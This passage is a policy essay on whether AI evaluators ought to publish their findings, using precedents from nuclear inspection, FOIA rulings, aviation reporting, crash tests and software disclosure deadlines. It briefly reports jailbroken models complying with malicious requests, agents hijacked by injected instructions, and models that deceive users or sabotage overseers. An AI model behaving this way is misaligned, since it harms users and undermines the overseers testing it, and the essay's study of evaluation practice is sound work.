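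Judge James Buckley, who wrote for the majority, reasoned that when the government compels companies to provide information, it mainly needs the information to be reliable. When companies volunteer information, the government also needs them to keep doing so, and they will probably stop if it discloses their secrets. Buckley called this "a matter of common sense" and did not require agencies to prove it in each case.

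Critical Mass warned that the rule would let agencies and companies cooperate to keep the public uninformed. It alleged that the NRC had planned much wider compulsory reporting until INPO offered to run a voluntary system instead. The majority replied that the act does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that gives the public the most information.

Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote the dissent. She objected that a company could now make information confidential by keeping it from the public long enough to establish a custom, and that judges would no longer ask whether the secrecy was justified. The reports would also have helped the public judge how well the NRC was doing its job.

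Ginsburg cited a dispute over silicone breast implants in which a manufacturer had voluntarily given the government animal test results that made its product look bad. A lower court had ordered the results released because the government could have compelled the company to supply them. Ginsburg feared that under the new rule agencies would fight harder to withhold such results, since companies do not customarily publish bad news about their own products.

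Buckley's prediction is strongest for a supplier that can stop dealing with the agency. Utilities could not stop dealing with the NRC, so releasing the reports might have made the utilities less candid without necessarily ending the supply. AI companies can mostly refuse to give evaluators access, so they are more like the supplier Buckley had in mind. For them, the argument depends on how much they would lose by refusing, which the court did not examine.

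### What Argus Leader changed

In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made it easier to justify keeping business information secret under the Freedom of Information Act. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked how much money individual shops took through food stamps. A trial court ordered the figures released because it found that disclosure could do the shops some competitive harm, but not substantial harm. Six of the nine justices reversed that decision. They found no requirement of substantial competitive harm in the act's wording, and considered only what "confidential" ordinarily meant when Congress passed the act in 1966.

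| Decision | Information the government requires | Information a company volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| *National Parks* (1974) | Confidential if release would probably impair the government's supply or cause substantial competitive harm | Same test |
| *Critical Mass* (1992) | Same as in 1974 | Confidential if the supplier would not customarily make it public |
| *Argus Leader* (2019) | Confidential at least if the owner keeps it private and the government promised privacy | Same test |

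Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by two colleagues, dissented in part and would still have required some showing of harm, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The majority left open whether the government always has to promise confidentiality. Crowell & Moring's *Multiple Post-Argus Decisions Hold No “Assurance of Confidentiality” Required* reports that several lower courts have since decided it does not. Under the Justice Department's guidance, *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, information is not confidential if the agency told the company beforehand that it would publish it.

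The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggested that the ruling could make some companies more willing to supply information. The same argument appears in *Critical Mass*, and it is still a prediction.

The decision probably protects documents that AI companies give privately to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's evaluator. It is less clear that the decision protects the centre's own test results, because Exemption 4 covers information "obtained from a person" outside the government. The centre could avoid much of this argument by telling companies before a test what it will publish.

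### NASA's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had descended too early because they misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake there and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how the crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976.

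The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system but asked NASA to run it. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that people would not trust one run by the agency that punishes them. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send NASA accounts of their own mistakes or of hazards they noticed. NASA's analysts remove identifying details and publish a selection of the reports in an online database. They have also sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a problem. NASA keeps less secret than INPO does, since the public can read about the hazard without learning who reported it.

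People who report also gain some legal protection. By regulation, the FAA generally may not use the reports to punish them, except where an accident or a crime is involved. If the FAA learns of an unintentional violation some other way, it can still record the violation but will usually waive the penalty if the person reported it in time. The deadline is ten days, according to General Aviation News (2019). The FAA acknowledges that some people may file reports to reduce their own blame. The system's popularity therefore does not show that confidentiality alone persuades people to report.

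NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports. The monthly averages below come from NASA presentations (2008, 2016 and 2021), and from General Aviation News and the aviation news site AIN (2025).

| Year | Average reports a month |
|---|---|
| 2007 | About 3,800 |
| 2015 | About 7,700 |
| 2017 | About 7,900 |
| 2019 | About 9,000 |
| 2020 | About 5,500 |
| 2025 | About 11,000 |

The fall in 2020 coincided with the collapse in air travel during the pandemic. The long rise is partly due to easier reporting. NASA introduced online forms in October 2007, and airlines that collect similar reports can now send them to NASA automatically. The figures show that a confidential system can keep people's cooperation for decades, but not how many people would have reported under a more open one.

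### Airlines' own programmes and why some lapsed

Many airlines run an Aviation Safety Action Program, in which employees report safety problems to their employer. A committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union reviews each report and decides how to respond. Employees who report honest mistakes generally avoid FAA penalties, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or deliberate disregard of safety.

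Regulators learn from such reports about many events they would otherwise miss. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (2026), which runs a programme for charter and business aviation, received 760 reports in the first half of 2026. Of these, 703 were sole-source, meaning that the FAA had no independent evidence of what happened. If fear of exposure had stopped people from reporting, the FAA would probably never have learned of most of these events.

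But a fall in reports is hard to interpret. When the foundation's numbers declined in 2025, it told AIN that flying might have become safer, winter weather might have raised the earlier figures, or fewer employees might be taking part. Apollo's milder recent findings about AI models are ambiguous in the same way.

Congress gave voluntary reports legal protection in 1996, and the FAA put it into effect in 2001 with a rule called Part 193. Under this rule, the FAA can promise not to release a type of safety information if it finds that the information helps the agency keep flying safe and that disclosure would discourage people from providing it. The FAA extended this protection to the airline programmes in 2003. It can still release information for some purposes, such as correcting a danger or supporting a criminal investigation. Officials must therefore decide that disclosure would discourage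 reporting, which the majority in *Critical Mass* assumed, but they rely on judgement rather than measurement.

Part 193 limits what the FAA releases, but it does not limit what an employer does with a report or what a court can order an airline to produce. Both gaps mattered in the late 2000s, when confidential reporting programmes for pilots lapsed at several airlines, including American, Delta, Comair and US Airways. American's pilots let theirs expire in October 2008 after a dispute about discipline. Their union, which said the company had punished pilots over things they reported, wanted firmer guarantees, but American wanted to keep some power to discipline them.

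Lawsuits were a second worry for pilots. In 2008 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that the families of people killed in a 2006 Comair crash could obtain reports from that airline's programme, because Congress had not exempted them from use in lawsuits. An earlier case had given similar reports at American some protection, so pilots could not be sure how a court would treat theirs. Litigation may have made unions more cautious, but the main public dispute at American was over discipline.

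American and its pilots later revived their programme. Press coverage is unlikely to have caused the lapses, because reporters could not normally see the reports. The lapses show that people will stop cooperating even with a confidential system if they do not trust someone inside it. Staff at an AI company who talk to an embedded evaluator may similarly worry more about their employer than about the press, especially after the dismissals at OpenAI.

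### The pilot survey that NASA withheld

NASA also surveyed pilots about safety instead of waiting for them to report problems. Between 2001 and 2004, its contractors interviewed about 24,000 airline pilots and several thousand private pilots by telephone, in a project that cost about $11 million. Such a survey can estimate how often incidents happen, which voluntary reports cannot do because nobody knows how many go unreported.

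The Associated Press asked NASA for the survey results, and NASA refused. In October 2007, the news agency reported that NASA feared the data could damage public confidence in airlines and hurt their business. Citing someone familiar with the survey, it also reported that pilots had described near-collisions and runway incidents at least twice as often as other government monitoring suggested.

The refusal probably caused more trouble than the survey would have. Members of Congress accused NASA of putting the airlines' interests above passengers' safety, and a House committee held a hearing later that month. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, rejected the reason NASA had given and promised to release what he could without identifying pilots. On 31 December, NASA published an edited version that was hard to analyse. Griffin said he saw little in it that should concern travellers. A National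 Academies committee later advised against using the published data to calculate rates or trends, because of problems with the survey's design and the data.

NASA first justified withholding the results by the fear that passengers would lose confidence in flying, which would be a reason to hide bad results even if every pilot were happy to see them published. The usual argument for confidential reporting is that people might otherwise stop answering questions, and Griffin's promise to protect pilots' identities addressed that risk. An AI company that asks for redactions may likewise be worried about leaks or about customers, but only the worry about leaks is a reason to remove details while still publishing the conclusion.

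Pilots kept using NASA's confidential reporting system after the dispute, and the average number of reports it received doubled between 2007 and 2015. Online forms and transfers from airlines account for some of this growth, so the dispute could have discouraged a few people without the totals showing it. The survey data also did not expose individual pilots, and people may tolerate publicity about their whole industry better than publicity about themselves.

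### How AI evaluation differs

NASA's system mostly collects information that only insiders have. According to a 2025 NASA filing, the reports come from individuals, not businesses. An AI evaluator needs a company's permission to test its model, but can then find a fault without any employee admitting a mistake. Confidential reporting therefore suits employees who want to tell an evaluator about unsafe practices better than it suits the evaluator's own findings.

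INPO is a closer comparison, because its inspectors judge plants they do not run. But they also work in the industry, and the companies they inspect have had less to fear from sharing technical knowledge than AI companies do. The Deepwater Horizon commission doubted that oil companies could simply copy INPO, partly because they use more varied technology and might not want competitors to see it. An AI version that borrowed inspectors from rival companies would have the same problem. Independent evaluators avoid some of this problem, but they lack the influence that chief executives have over their peers.

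The public also has other ways to learn about nuclear plants and aircraft. The NRC inspects plants independently of INPO, and utilities must report certain events to it. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes its conclusions, which can name the airline and the manufacturer. It adopted 1,436 investigative reports in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report to Congress*. The public loses less when near-misses are kept anonymous because an airline cannot keep a crash secret. The United States has no comparable investigator for AI, so if evaluators kept their results private, the public would often have only the company's own account of a new model.

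INPO's grades could influence plants without being public because other people acted on them. A poor grade could raise a plant's insurance premiums and embarrass its chief executive in front of his peers, and INPO told the NRC about serious problems. Transluce's unredacted report on OpenAI will similarly go to an oversight committee, but that committee belongs to the organisation under review, and no AI company has to satisfy an insurer like the utilities' own. Congress has not given any agency power over AI models comparable to the NRC's power to close a nuclear plant.

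## Crash tests, workplace inspections and other tests that need no consent

INPO needs a utility's permission to inspect a nuclear plant, just as METR needs Anthropic's permission to test an unreleased model. Car makers have much less control over crash tests, because anyone can buy a car and test it. A company that can't stop a test can't respond to bad publicity by refusing the next one. Car makers attacked the tests after their first bad results, but within a few years they were paying for the tests themselves.

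### Seven small cars in 1997

In the mid-1990s European law required only one crash test of new cars, at 30 mph and without dummies. A car passed or failed depending on how far its steering wheel moved, and nobody published the result, according to The AA's *20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017). The AA, a British motoring organisation, helped found the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) with several governments and an international federation of motoring clubs. Euro NCAP adopted the more realistic tests that regulators were about to introduce, but ran the frontal crash at 40 mph instead of 35 mph.

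Euro NCAP published its first results on 4 February 1997. Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* (2017) lists the scores of seven popular small cars, out of four stars, for protecting the adults inside. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three stars. The Fiat Punto, Nissan Micra, Vauxhall Corsa and Renault Clio got two, and the Rover 100 got one. Euro NCAP (1997) reported that in the Rover's frontal crash, the driver's door split apart and the steering wheel moved back 312 millimetres. Afterwards the testers needed tools to open the door.

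All seven cars met the legal standard, and the industry attacked the tests for going beyond it. Green (1997), a columnist for The Independent, reported that Rover and the industry's trade body called the test speed too high and the tests unrepresentative. One publicist argued that a front end strong enough to do well in the tests would crush the rear ends of other cars in minor collisions. Manufacturers also said no car could earn four stars.

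Five months later Volvo's S40 was the only one of 13 family cars in its round to earn four stars, according to Euro NCAP. This disproved the industry's claim, but it didn't show that publicity had made cars safer, because Volvo could hardly have redesigned the car in five months.

Sales of the Rover 100 "tanked", according to evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20*, and Rover withdrew the car within six months, although it could legally have stayed on sale until 2003. The AA attributes the withdrawal directly to the test. But the design was almost 17 years old, and Green thought Rover had kept selling it only because the company could not afford a replacement. The publicity probably led Rover to withdraw the car sooner, but it had little time left anyway.

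### Why manufacturers came to take part

*The European New Car Assessment Programme* (van Ratingen, Williams and colleagues, 2016) recounts that manufacturers soon set aside their objections and began sponsoring tests of their own cars. Michiel van Ratingen runs Euro NCAP, so this is an insider's history. In June 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn five stars, which Euro NCAP had made possible by adding a test in which the car hits a pole sideways. According to the European Commission, some people then suggested that five stars was too much to ask of a small car, until the Renault Modus earned them in November 2004. About 90% of new cars sold now have a valid rating, according to Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing*.

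The payoff model from the first section suggests why resistance ended. In that model, a company that refused got 0 because its refusal prevented the test. If the test happens anyway and the tester always publishes, the company faces an expected loss of 4 from a bad result and an expected gain of 1.8 from a clean one, whether or not it cooperates. Cooperating adds a gain of 2 from working with the tester and learning of faults early. Refusing therefore yields −2.2, which is worse than the −0.2 from cooperating.

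Euro NCAP's rules put manufacturers in much the same position. When a car is already on sale, Euro NCAP generally buys it anonymously from a dealer and tells the manufacturer once it has reached the laboratory, according to *The Car Selection Explained*. If a new model has no rating six months after the first registrations, a member organisation can pay for the test. A manufacturer that then withholds required data gets no score for the part of the assessment that needs it, under Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025). Many manufacturers want a rating ready for a model's launch, so they let Euro NCAP pick cars at random from early production. Manufacturers often ask for this early testing, which otherwise resembles pre-deployment access to AI models.

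The rules also give manufacturers some protection. Euro NCAP keeps their technical data confidential and may let them fix a fault and repeat the test. If an airbag fails, for example, the manufacturer has to find the cause, change its production line, update every car already sold and pay for the new test. Euro NCAP then publishes only the new result. Anthropic was more open about the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, since it published Apollo's advice even after fixing the model.

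Manufacturers faced legal pressure as well as publicity. From October 1998 new models had to pass realistic crash tests, and van Ratingen and colleagues acknowledge that Euro NCAP's first years coincided with this change. But the AA puts the legal minimum at roughly one star, so the law alone can't explain why manufacturers aimed for four or five.

Carmakers made much less effort to protect pedestrians. None of the first seven cars tested did well on pedestrian protection, and years later the European Commission reported that fewer than 7% of the cars tested had earned even three stars for it. Features such as pop-up bonnets that cushion pedestrians remained uncommon until 2009, when Euro NCAP merged its separate scores into one overall rating and the EU adopted new rules. Car buyers presumably cared more about their own safety than about that of people they might hit. AI customers may similarly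 care more about whether a model deceives them than about whether it could help someone else build a weapon, so publicity may do less to reduce the dangers that worry evaluators most.

Some manufacturers also designed for the test itself. In the frontal crash test, the dummy's knees always hit the same small areas below the dashboard, and manufacturers generally kept those areas free of hard parts. In real accidents, people's knees hit almost anything within reach. Euro NCAP therefore inspects the whole area and deducts points for hazards that the dummy missed.

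### How press releases changed neighbouring workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces workplace safety law in the United States. An employer can insist that OSHA inspectors get a warrant but can't normally keep them out for good. In 2009 OSHA began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications when an inspection led to a large penalty. The threshold was $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020).

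Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this threshold to measure the effect of the publicity. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA was more likely to publicise the larger penalty. For workplaces just above and just below the threshold, Johnson compared what inspectors found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres.

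If the original penalty was just above the threshold, inspectors later found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at these neighbours. But OSHA didn't apply its rule consistently, and crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the estimated effect of an actual press release, about 1.7 fewer violations, a 73% fall from the roughly 2.3 that inspectors otherwise found.

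The effect was smaller over larger areas, as Johnson reports in an appendix.

| Distance from the publicised workplace | Fewer violations per inspection | Approximate fall |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 km | 1.68 | 73% |
| Within 10 km | 0.84 | 37% |
| Within 25 km | 0.81 | 37% |
| Within 50 km | 0.66 | 30% |

Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve as much as one press release. But the standard error of the five-kilometre estimate is 0.64, so violations could plausibly have fallen by anywhere from about a fifth to 100%.

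Employers seem to have feared the publicity itself. A former head of OSHA told Johnson that company lawyers said their clients worried more about appearing in a press release than about the fine, Duke University's Sanford School of Public Policy reported. But the press releases had practically no effect in areas where few workplaces were unionised. Johnson thinks this is because bad publicity strengthens workers' demands, which unions help them press. An embarrassing AI evaluation may likewise have little effect on a company unless its staff or customers can act on it.

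Edwin Foulke, another former head of OSHA, doubted that the effect would last. Johnson's figures are partial evidence against this, since neighbouring workplaces still had fewer violations two to three years later. In Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming*, Foulke also pointed out that an employer with a hundred minor violations would escape publicity if no large penalty followed. This is a fair criticism of any rule that publicises only the most dramatic failures.

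Johnson measured how well employers complied with safety rules, not how willing they were to admit inspectors. OSHA could inspect neighbouring employers whatever they thought of its press releases. An AI company that reads bad headlines about a rival might fix similar faults in its own models but also give evaluators less access. The study is good evidence that publicity can improve safety, but not that companies will keep giving access when they are free to refuse.

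### How Oracle closed its database to testers

Someone who buys a car owns it and can crash-test it, but commercial software customers often get only a licence, which can forbid them to publish test results.

In the early 1980s David DeWitt, Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill, researchers at the University of Wisconsin, developed a standard set of tests for databases, the programs that store and search records. DeWitt later explained in *The Wisconsin Benchmark* that his group needed a way to measure DIRECT, a database machine it had built. The researchers also tested commercial products and published the results, which showed that Oracle's database was very slow.

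Oracle had some grounds for complaint, because the tests measured how a system performed with only one user at a time, a limitation that DeWitt (1983) warned about. But DeWitt later told eWeek that Larry Ellison, who ran Oracle, had telephoned the chair of DeWitt's department. *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired for benchmarking* repeats hearsay that Ellison wanted DeWitt dismissed.

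Oracle then changed its licence to forbid publishing test results without its consent. Other companies copied this "DeWitt clause" until it became standard in the industry, according to Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021). *The DeWitt Clause* quotes Microsoft's version for its SQL Server database, which requires customers to get the company's "prior written approval" before disclosing test results to anyone else.

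The DeWitt clause is one of the clearest examples of a chilling effect. Oracle responded to one embarrassing result by restricting all later ones, and companies that had not had a similar embarrassment did the same. However, the accounts come mainly from DeWitt and critics of the clause, so Oracle's reasons are less well documented than Facebook's reasons for breaking up the CrowdTangle team.

Customers could still test the software privately, but the public learned less. Some researchers published comparisons without naming the systems, so buyers could not use the results to choose between products. Wheeler argues in *The DeWitt clause's censorship should be illegal* that many researchers never start such tests because they know they could not publish the results. Tests that never started are hard to count, so the size of this loss is unknown.

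Courts do not always uphold such clauses. In 2003 a New York court stopped the software company Network Associates from using a clause that barred customers from publishing reviews or test results without its approval. The court objected that the wording could mislead customers about their rights, so it did not decide whether a clearer ban would be lawful.

Some companies have also dropped the restriction by choice. Databricks removed its clause in November 2021, and PlanetScale, another database company, later did the same. But Dicken writes in *Transparency in benchmarking* that many cloud providers still restrict comparisons.

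Amazon found another way around the DeWitt clause. Its cloud terms allow it to test the products of companies that accept them and publish the results, even if those companies' own terms forbid it. Small Datum's *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020) suggests that Amazon could use this to respond to competitors that restrict testing, though its author is not a lawyer. Amazon can demand such terms because other companies want to use its cloud, but a university or nonprofit evaluator has much less bargaining power.

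### Tests of AI models already on the market

Outsiders can test some AI models without the developer's consent, just as they can test cars without the manufacturer's. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download a model and run it without telling the company. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation therefore needed no agreement with DeepSeek to test its models.

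The centre published a critical report on three DeepSeek models on 30 September 2025. When its testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. The centre later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI.

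DeepSeek kept publishing weights after the report, including those of V4-Pro. It could have denied the centre access only by no longer publishing weights, which would also have kept them from the developers who build on its models.

The centre is part of the US Commerce Department, which has an interest in making American products look good. This doesn't make the results wrong, and other researchers can check them by downloading the same weights. The larger problem is that the centre can freely publicise the faults of Chinese models, while it tests unreleased American models on terms the public has not seen. The published record may therefore make American models look safer than they are compared with Chinese ones. It could also give companies a reason to keep their weights private, since publishing them makes unwelcome tests easier.

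Evaluators can test a closed model without an agreement only if the company tolerates it. They can pay for access like any other customer, but the company runs the model on its own computers and can close the account. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, and that this has led to calls for legal protection.

Contracts can also restrict tests of downloadable models if the evaluator runs them on a host's computers. Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (*IB2*, 2026) ran the same open model, Qwen3.6-27B, through three hosts on office tasks, such as working with documents and spreadsheets. It scored 26.12 through DeepInfra and 62.25 through CoreWeave. DeepInfra rejected requests with more than four images, and CoreWeave cut off long answers well below its advertised limit.

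The third host passed all the preliminary checks, but its terms prohibit benchmarking, so the researchers left out its name. The ban hid a favourable result, and outsiders cannot reproduce the test because they don't know which host to use. An evaluator with enough computing power could have run the model itself and avoided the problem.

### What tests of released models miss

Even without contractual limits, tests of a released model cover much less than a company could allow an evaluator to see.

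| What an evaluator might examine | Closed model on sale | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| The released version's behaviour | Yes, within the seller's terms | Yes |
| The model without its safeguards | Usually not | Often, after further training to remove them |
| Earlier versions from training | No | Only if the company publishes them |
| How the company uses its models internally | No | No |

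A model without its safeguards can behave very differently from the version on sale, as Apollo found with GPT-5. An evaluator that could only buy the version on sale would have missed this, even though thieves or skilled jailbreakers might get past the safeguards.

A customer who bought Claude Opus 4 could not have found what Apollo found in the early snapshot, because Anthropic changed the model before releasing it. A test of a released model also comes too late to stop the release.

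The most serious gap in testing without consent is internal use, because an AI system can do harm before its developer sells it. Euro NCAP misses little by testing only cars that people can buy, since a prototype that never leaves the factory is little danger to the public. METR's November assessment of Anthropic also depended on internal evidence that no customer could have obtained.

Tests of released models can still give companies a reason to grant earlier access. Suppose that an evaluator denied access before release will test the public version and publish a share s of the faults that an earlier test would have found. In the payoff model, the company then gets −2.2s from refusing access, compared with −0.2 from granting it and accepting full publication. The company does better to grant access if s is above about 0.09, or one fault in eleven.

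This result depends heavily on the invented numbers. If a published fault lowers the company's payoff by 15 instead of 10, granting access yields −2.2 and refusing yields −4.2s, where s is the share of faults the later test finds. Granting access is then better only if the later test finds more than half the faults. That share is realistic for a car, because the released car contains almost everything its testers want to examine. A later test of an AI model may find less if the most damaging evidence is in an earlier version or in the company's internal records.

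## Publication deadlines for software flaws

Oracle could stop customers from publishing test results by banning this in its licence. Other software companies threatened or sued people who found security flaws in their products. Many of these companies now routinely receive flaw reports, often with a date on which the finder will publish the details.

### Cisco's lawsuit against Michael Lynn

In July 2005, Michael Lynn was due to speak at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas about a flaw in Cisco's routers, the machines that direct internet traffic. His employer, Internet Security Systems (ISS), withdrew the talk two days beforehand at Cisco's urging, according to eWeek's *Lessons to Learn from Cisco vs. Lynn*. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway. He told the audience he was about to be sued and asked whether anyone could give him a job, according to Schneier on Security's *Cisco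 Harasses Security Researcher* (2005).

Cisco and ISS sued Lynn and the conference organisers. iTnews' *Cisco researcher quits to expose critical IOS flaws* reports the companies' claim that the talk contained intellectual property Lynn had obtained illegally. The two sides settled within 24 hours, and a federal judge permanently barred Lynn and the organisers from spreading the material further.

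Cisco denied that it was punishing anyone for finding a flaw. In its *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005), it objected to how Lynn published the flaw and mentioned an alternative talk that would have covered it without revealing Cisco's code. The distinction has some merit, because code can help attackers. But Cisco had been shipping repaired software since April, and in the same statement it promised customers a security advisory within a day, probably sooner than they would have received one without the talk.

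The lawsuit may have frightened other researchers, but Cisco could not stop them from buying a router and looking for flaws. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of flaws that Google's researchers have reported, includes two sent to Cisco on 8 October 2026, each with a deadline for a fix.

### The 45-day and 90-day rules

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the maker first and withholds the details from the public to give the maker time to fix it. This practice is older than the Lynn case. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University passes reports from finders to makers. CERT/CC (2000) announced that, from 9 October 2000, it would publish each flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed.

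The 45-day limit remains in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, with exceptions. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using a flaw, or later if the repair requires changing an industry standard. It negotiates dates with makers but makes the final decision. A maker that disputes a finding can have its statement published with the report. CERT/CC thinks 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet. It also argues that without responsible disclosure, finders often feel they have to publish a flaw to force the maker to act.

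Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software made by Google and others, gives makers longer. For more than a decade, Google's researchers had let makers choose when to publish, but many fixes took over six months and some flaws were never fixed (Google Project Zero, 2019). The team therefore adopted a deadline of 90 days.

Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives a software maker 90 days from the report of a flaw to release a fix. If the maker meets that deadline, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. If not, it publishes them on day 90. A maker that expects to have a fix by day 104 can ask for a 14-day grace period, and the details then come out on day 120. When attackers are already using a flaw, the maker gets seven days instead of 90.

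In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing flaws before anyone had fixed them, within about a week of reporting them to the maker. It names the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but gives no technical details. Willis (2025) explained that fixes are often delayed as they pass from one company to another. A chip maker may fix its driver, for example, long before phone makers pass the fix on to their customers. With early notice, the phone makers know to expect a fix. Willis conceded that the notices may also bring unwelcome attention to makers that have nobody further down the chain to warn.

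For example, Project Zero reported one of Apple's flaws on 10 September 2026, so the early notice was due by about 17 September and the deadline was 9 December. Apple fixed the flaw on 26 October, 46 days after the report. The other two rows give the dates that would have applied if Apple had been slower.

| Apple's response | Date of fix | Details due |
|---|---|---|
| Fix on day 46 (what happened) | 26 October 2026 | 25 November 2026 |
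| Fix during the grace period | 10 to 23 December 2026 | 8 January 2027 |
| No fix and no grace period | None by the deadline | 9 December 2026 |

Ian McKellar, a reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), pointed out that Google benefits when Project Zero reduces confidence in competitors' products, so the team has to hold Google to the same standard. Project Zero does at least publicise Google's failures. On 3 November 2026, five of the six overdue flaws on its list were in Google's own products.

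### Whether publication speeds up repairs

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website. They estimated that once a flaw became public, its maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For a maker with a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any day, that would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40. Makers also responded faster to more severe flaws.

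A later analysis of the researchers' data, The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), makes the result less certain. In the raw figures for 2001 to 2003, makers took longer to patch public flaws than private ones. This may be because finders tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and makers dealt with those first. After adjustment for severity and other factors, private flaws took an estimated 35% longer to patch, or 63% longer in a revised model.

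But the blog's interpretation of its first model seems to be wrong. In this type of model, a positive coefficient means that patches arrive sooner. The printed coefficients therefore imply that makers patched private flaws faster on average in 2001 and 2002, and more slowly only in 2003. The model also fitted the data poorly, so it is weak evidence either way.

Arora and colleagues studied what happens after a flaw is published, but a deadline is supposed to make the software's maker act before then. Project Zero's own figures are more relevant to whether deadlines do that.

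| Period | Flaws counted | Fixed within 90 days | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To February 2015 | 154 fixed flaws | 85% | Fixed later |
| 2019 to 2021 | 346 fixed flaws | 84% | 10% fixed in the grace period, 5% later |
| February 2015 to July 2025 | 1,927 flaws | 85% | 12% fixed in the grace period, 3% published without a fix |

Makers have therefore met the deadline, with or without the grace period, in the great majority of cases. Google (2015) also reported rapid improvement, with makers meeting the deadline for 95% of the flaws that were both reported and fixed since October 2014. That figure was too high because flaws reported in December or later were less than 90 days old when Google published it, so slower repairs were not yet counted.

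The average repair time fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021, according to Schoen (2022). Schoen cautioned that the numbers were small and that the average could also shift if Project Zero's researchers changed which products they studied. Oracle was the slowest of the makers listed separately, missing the deadline and grace period for four of its seven flaws.

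No comparison group shows how fast makers would have fixed the same flaws without a deadline. Google's account of its earlier, open-ended approach suggests a large improvement, but it doesn't give the number of flaws this is based on. Project Zero acknowledges that some makers prioritize its reports over those without a deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying other repairs.

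### Deadlines, bounties and legal protection

If a software maker ignores Project Zero, Project Zero still publishes the flaw, and the maker loses the chance to fix it first. Makers therefore have a strong reason to cooperate even if they dislike the publicity. Car makers were in a similar position once Euro NCAP could buy their cars without asking.

Companies can also encourage reports with bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find flaws. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI paid security bounties for 409 flaws between April 2023 and March 2026. Bounties may well persuade independent researchers to go to the company first, but they are a poor explanation for Project Zero's results, because its researchers are Google employees and their deadline applies whether or not the software's maker pays.

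Legal protection in the United States came later than the deadlines. According to CyberScoop, the Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek criminal charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. Project Zero had been enforcing its deadline for more than seven years by then. The announcement would not have helped Lynn much, since Cisco's case against him was a civil suit.

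HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* lists a 2016 French law that protects people who report a flaw in good faith, provided they report it only to the national cybersecurity agency. Makers of connected devices sold in the EU must have a coordinated disclosure policy by December 2027.

Deadlines are the most convincing explanation for the faster repairs. Legal protection probably matters more to people without a powerful employer, such as Lynn, who had just quit his job, than to researchers at Google, which can afford a long lawsuit.

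### Applying a deadline to an AI model

A deadline might make AI companies more willing to let evaluators publish everything. In the payoff model from the first section, an adverse finding lowered the company's payoff by 10, and the expected payoff was −0.2 when publication was certain. If the company can repair the fault before publication, the finding should do less harm. If the loss fell to 5, the expected payoff would be 2 − (0.4 × 5) + (0.6 × 3) = 1.8, so the company would give access even though every finding would eventually become public.

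This works only if the company can repair the fault in time. A programmer can often fix a software flaw by correcting the faulty lines, but a model's tendency to deceive users may have no specific location to correct. Suppose retraining reduced the deception from 20% of test runs to 2%. The company and the evaluator could disagree about whether that counts as a fix, which matters under Project Zero's rule because the 30-day period starts with the fix. The company and the evaluator would need to agree on a threshold beforehand, and on new tests that the company had not trained the model to pass.

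The reasons for delaying publication also vary with the type of flaw. Project Zero argues that its reports give attackers little immediate help, because turning one into a working attack usually takes substantial further research. A jailbreak can be easier to use, since anyone may be able to copy the prompt. A finding that a model sabotages its overseers is of almost no use to attackers, so there is less reason to delay publishing it.

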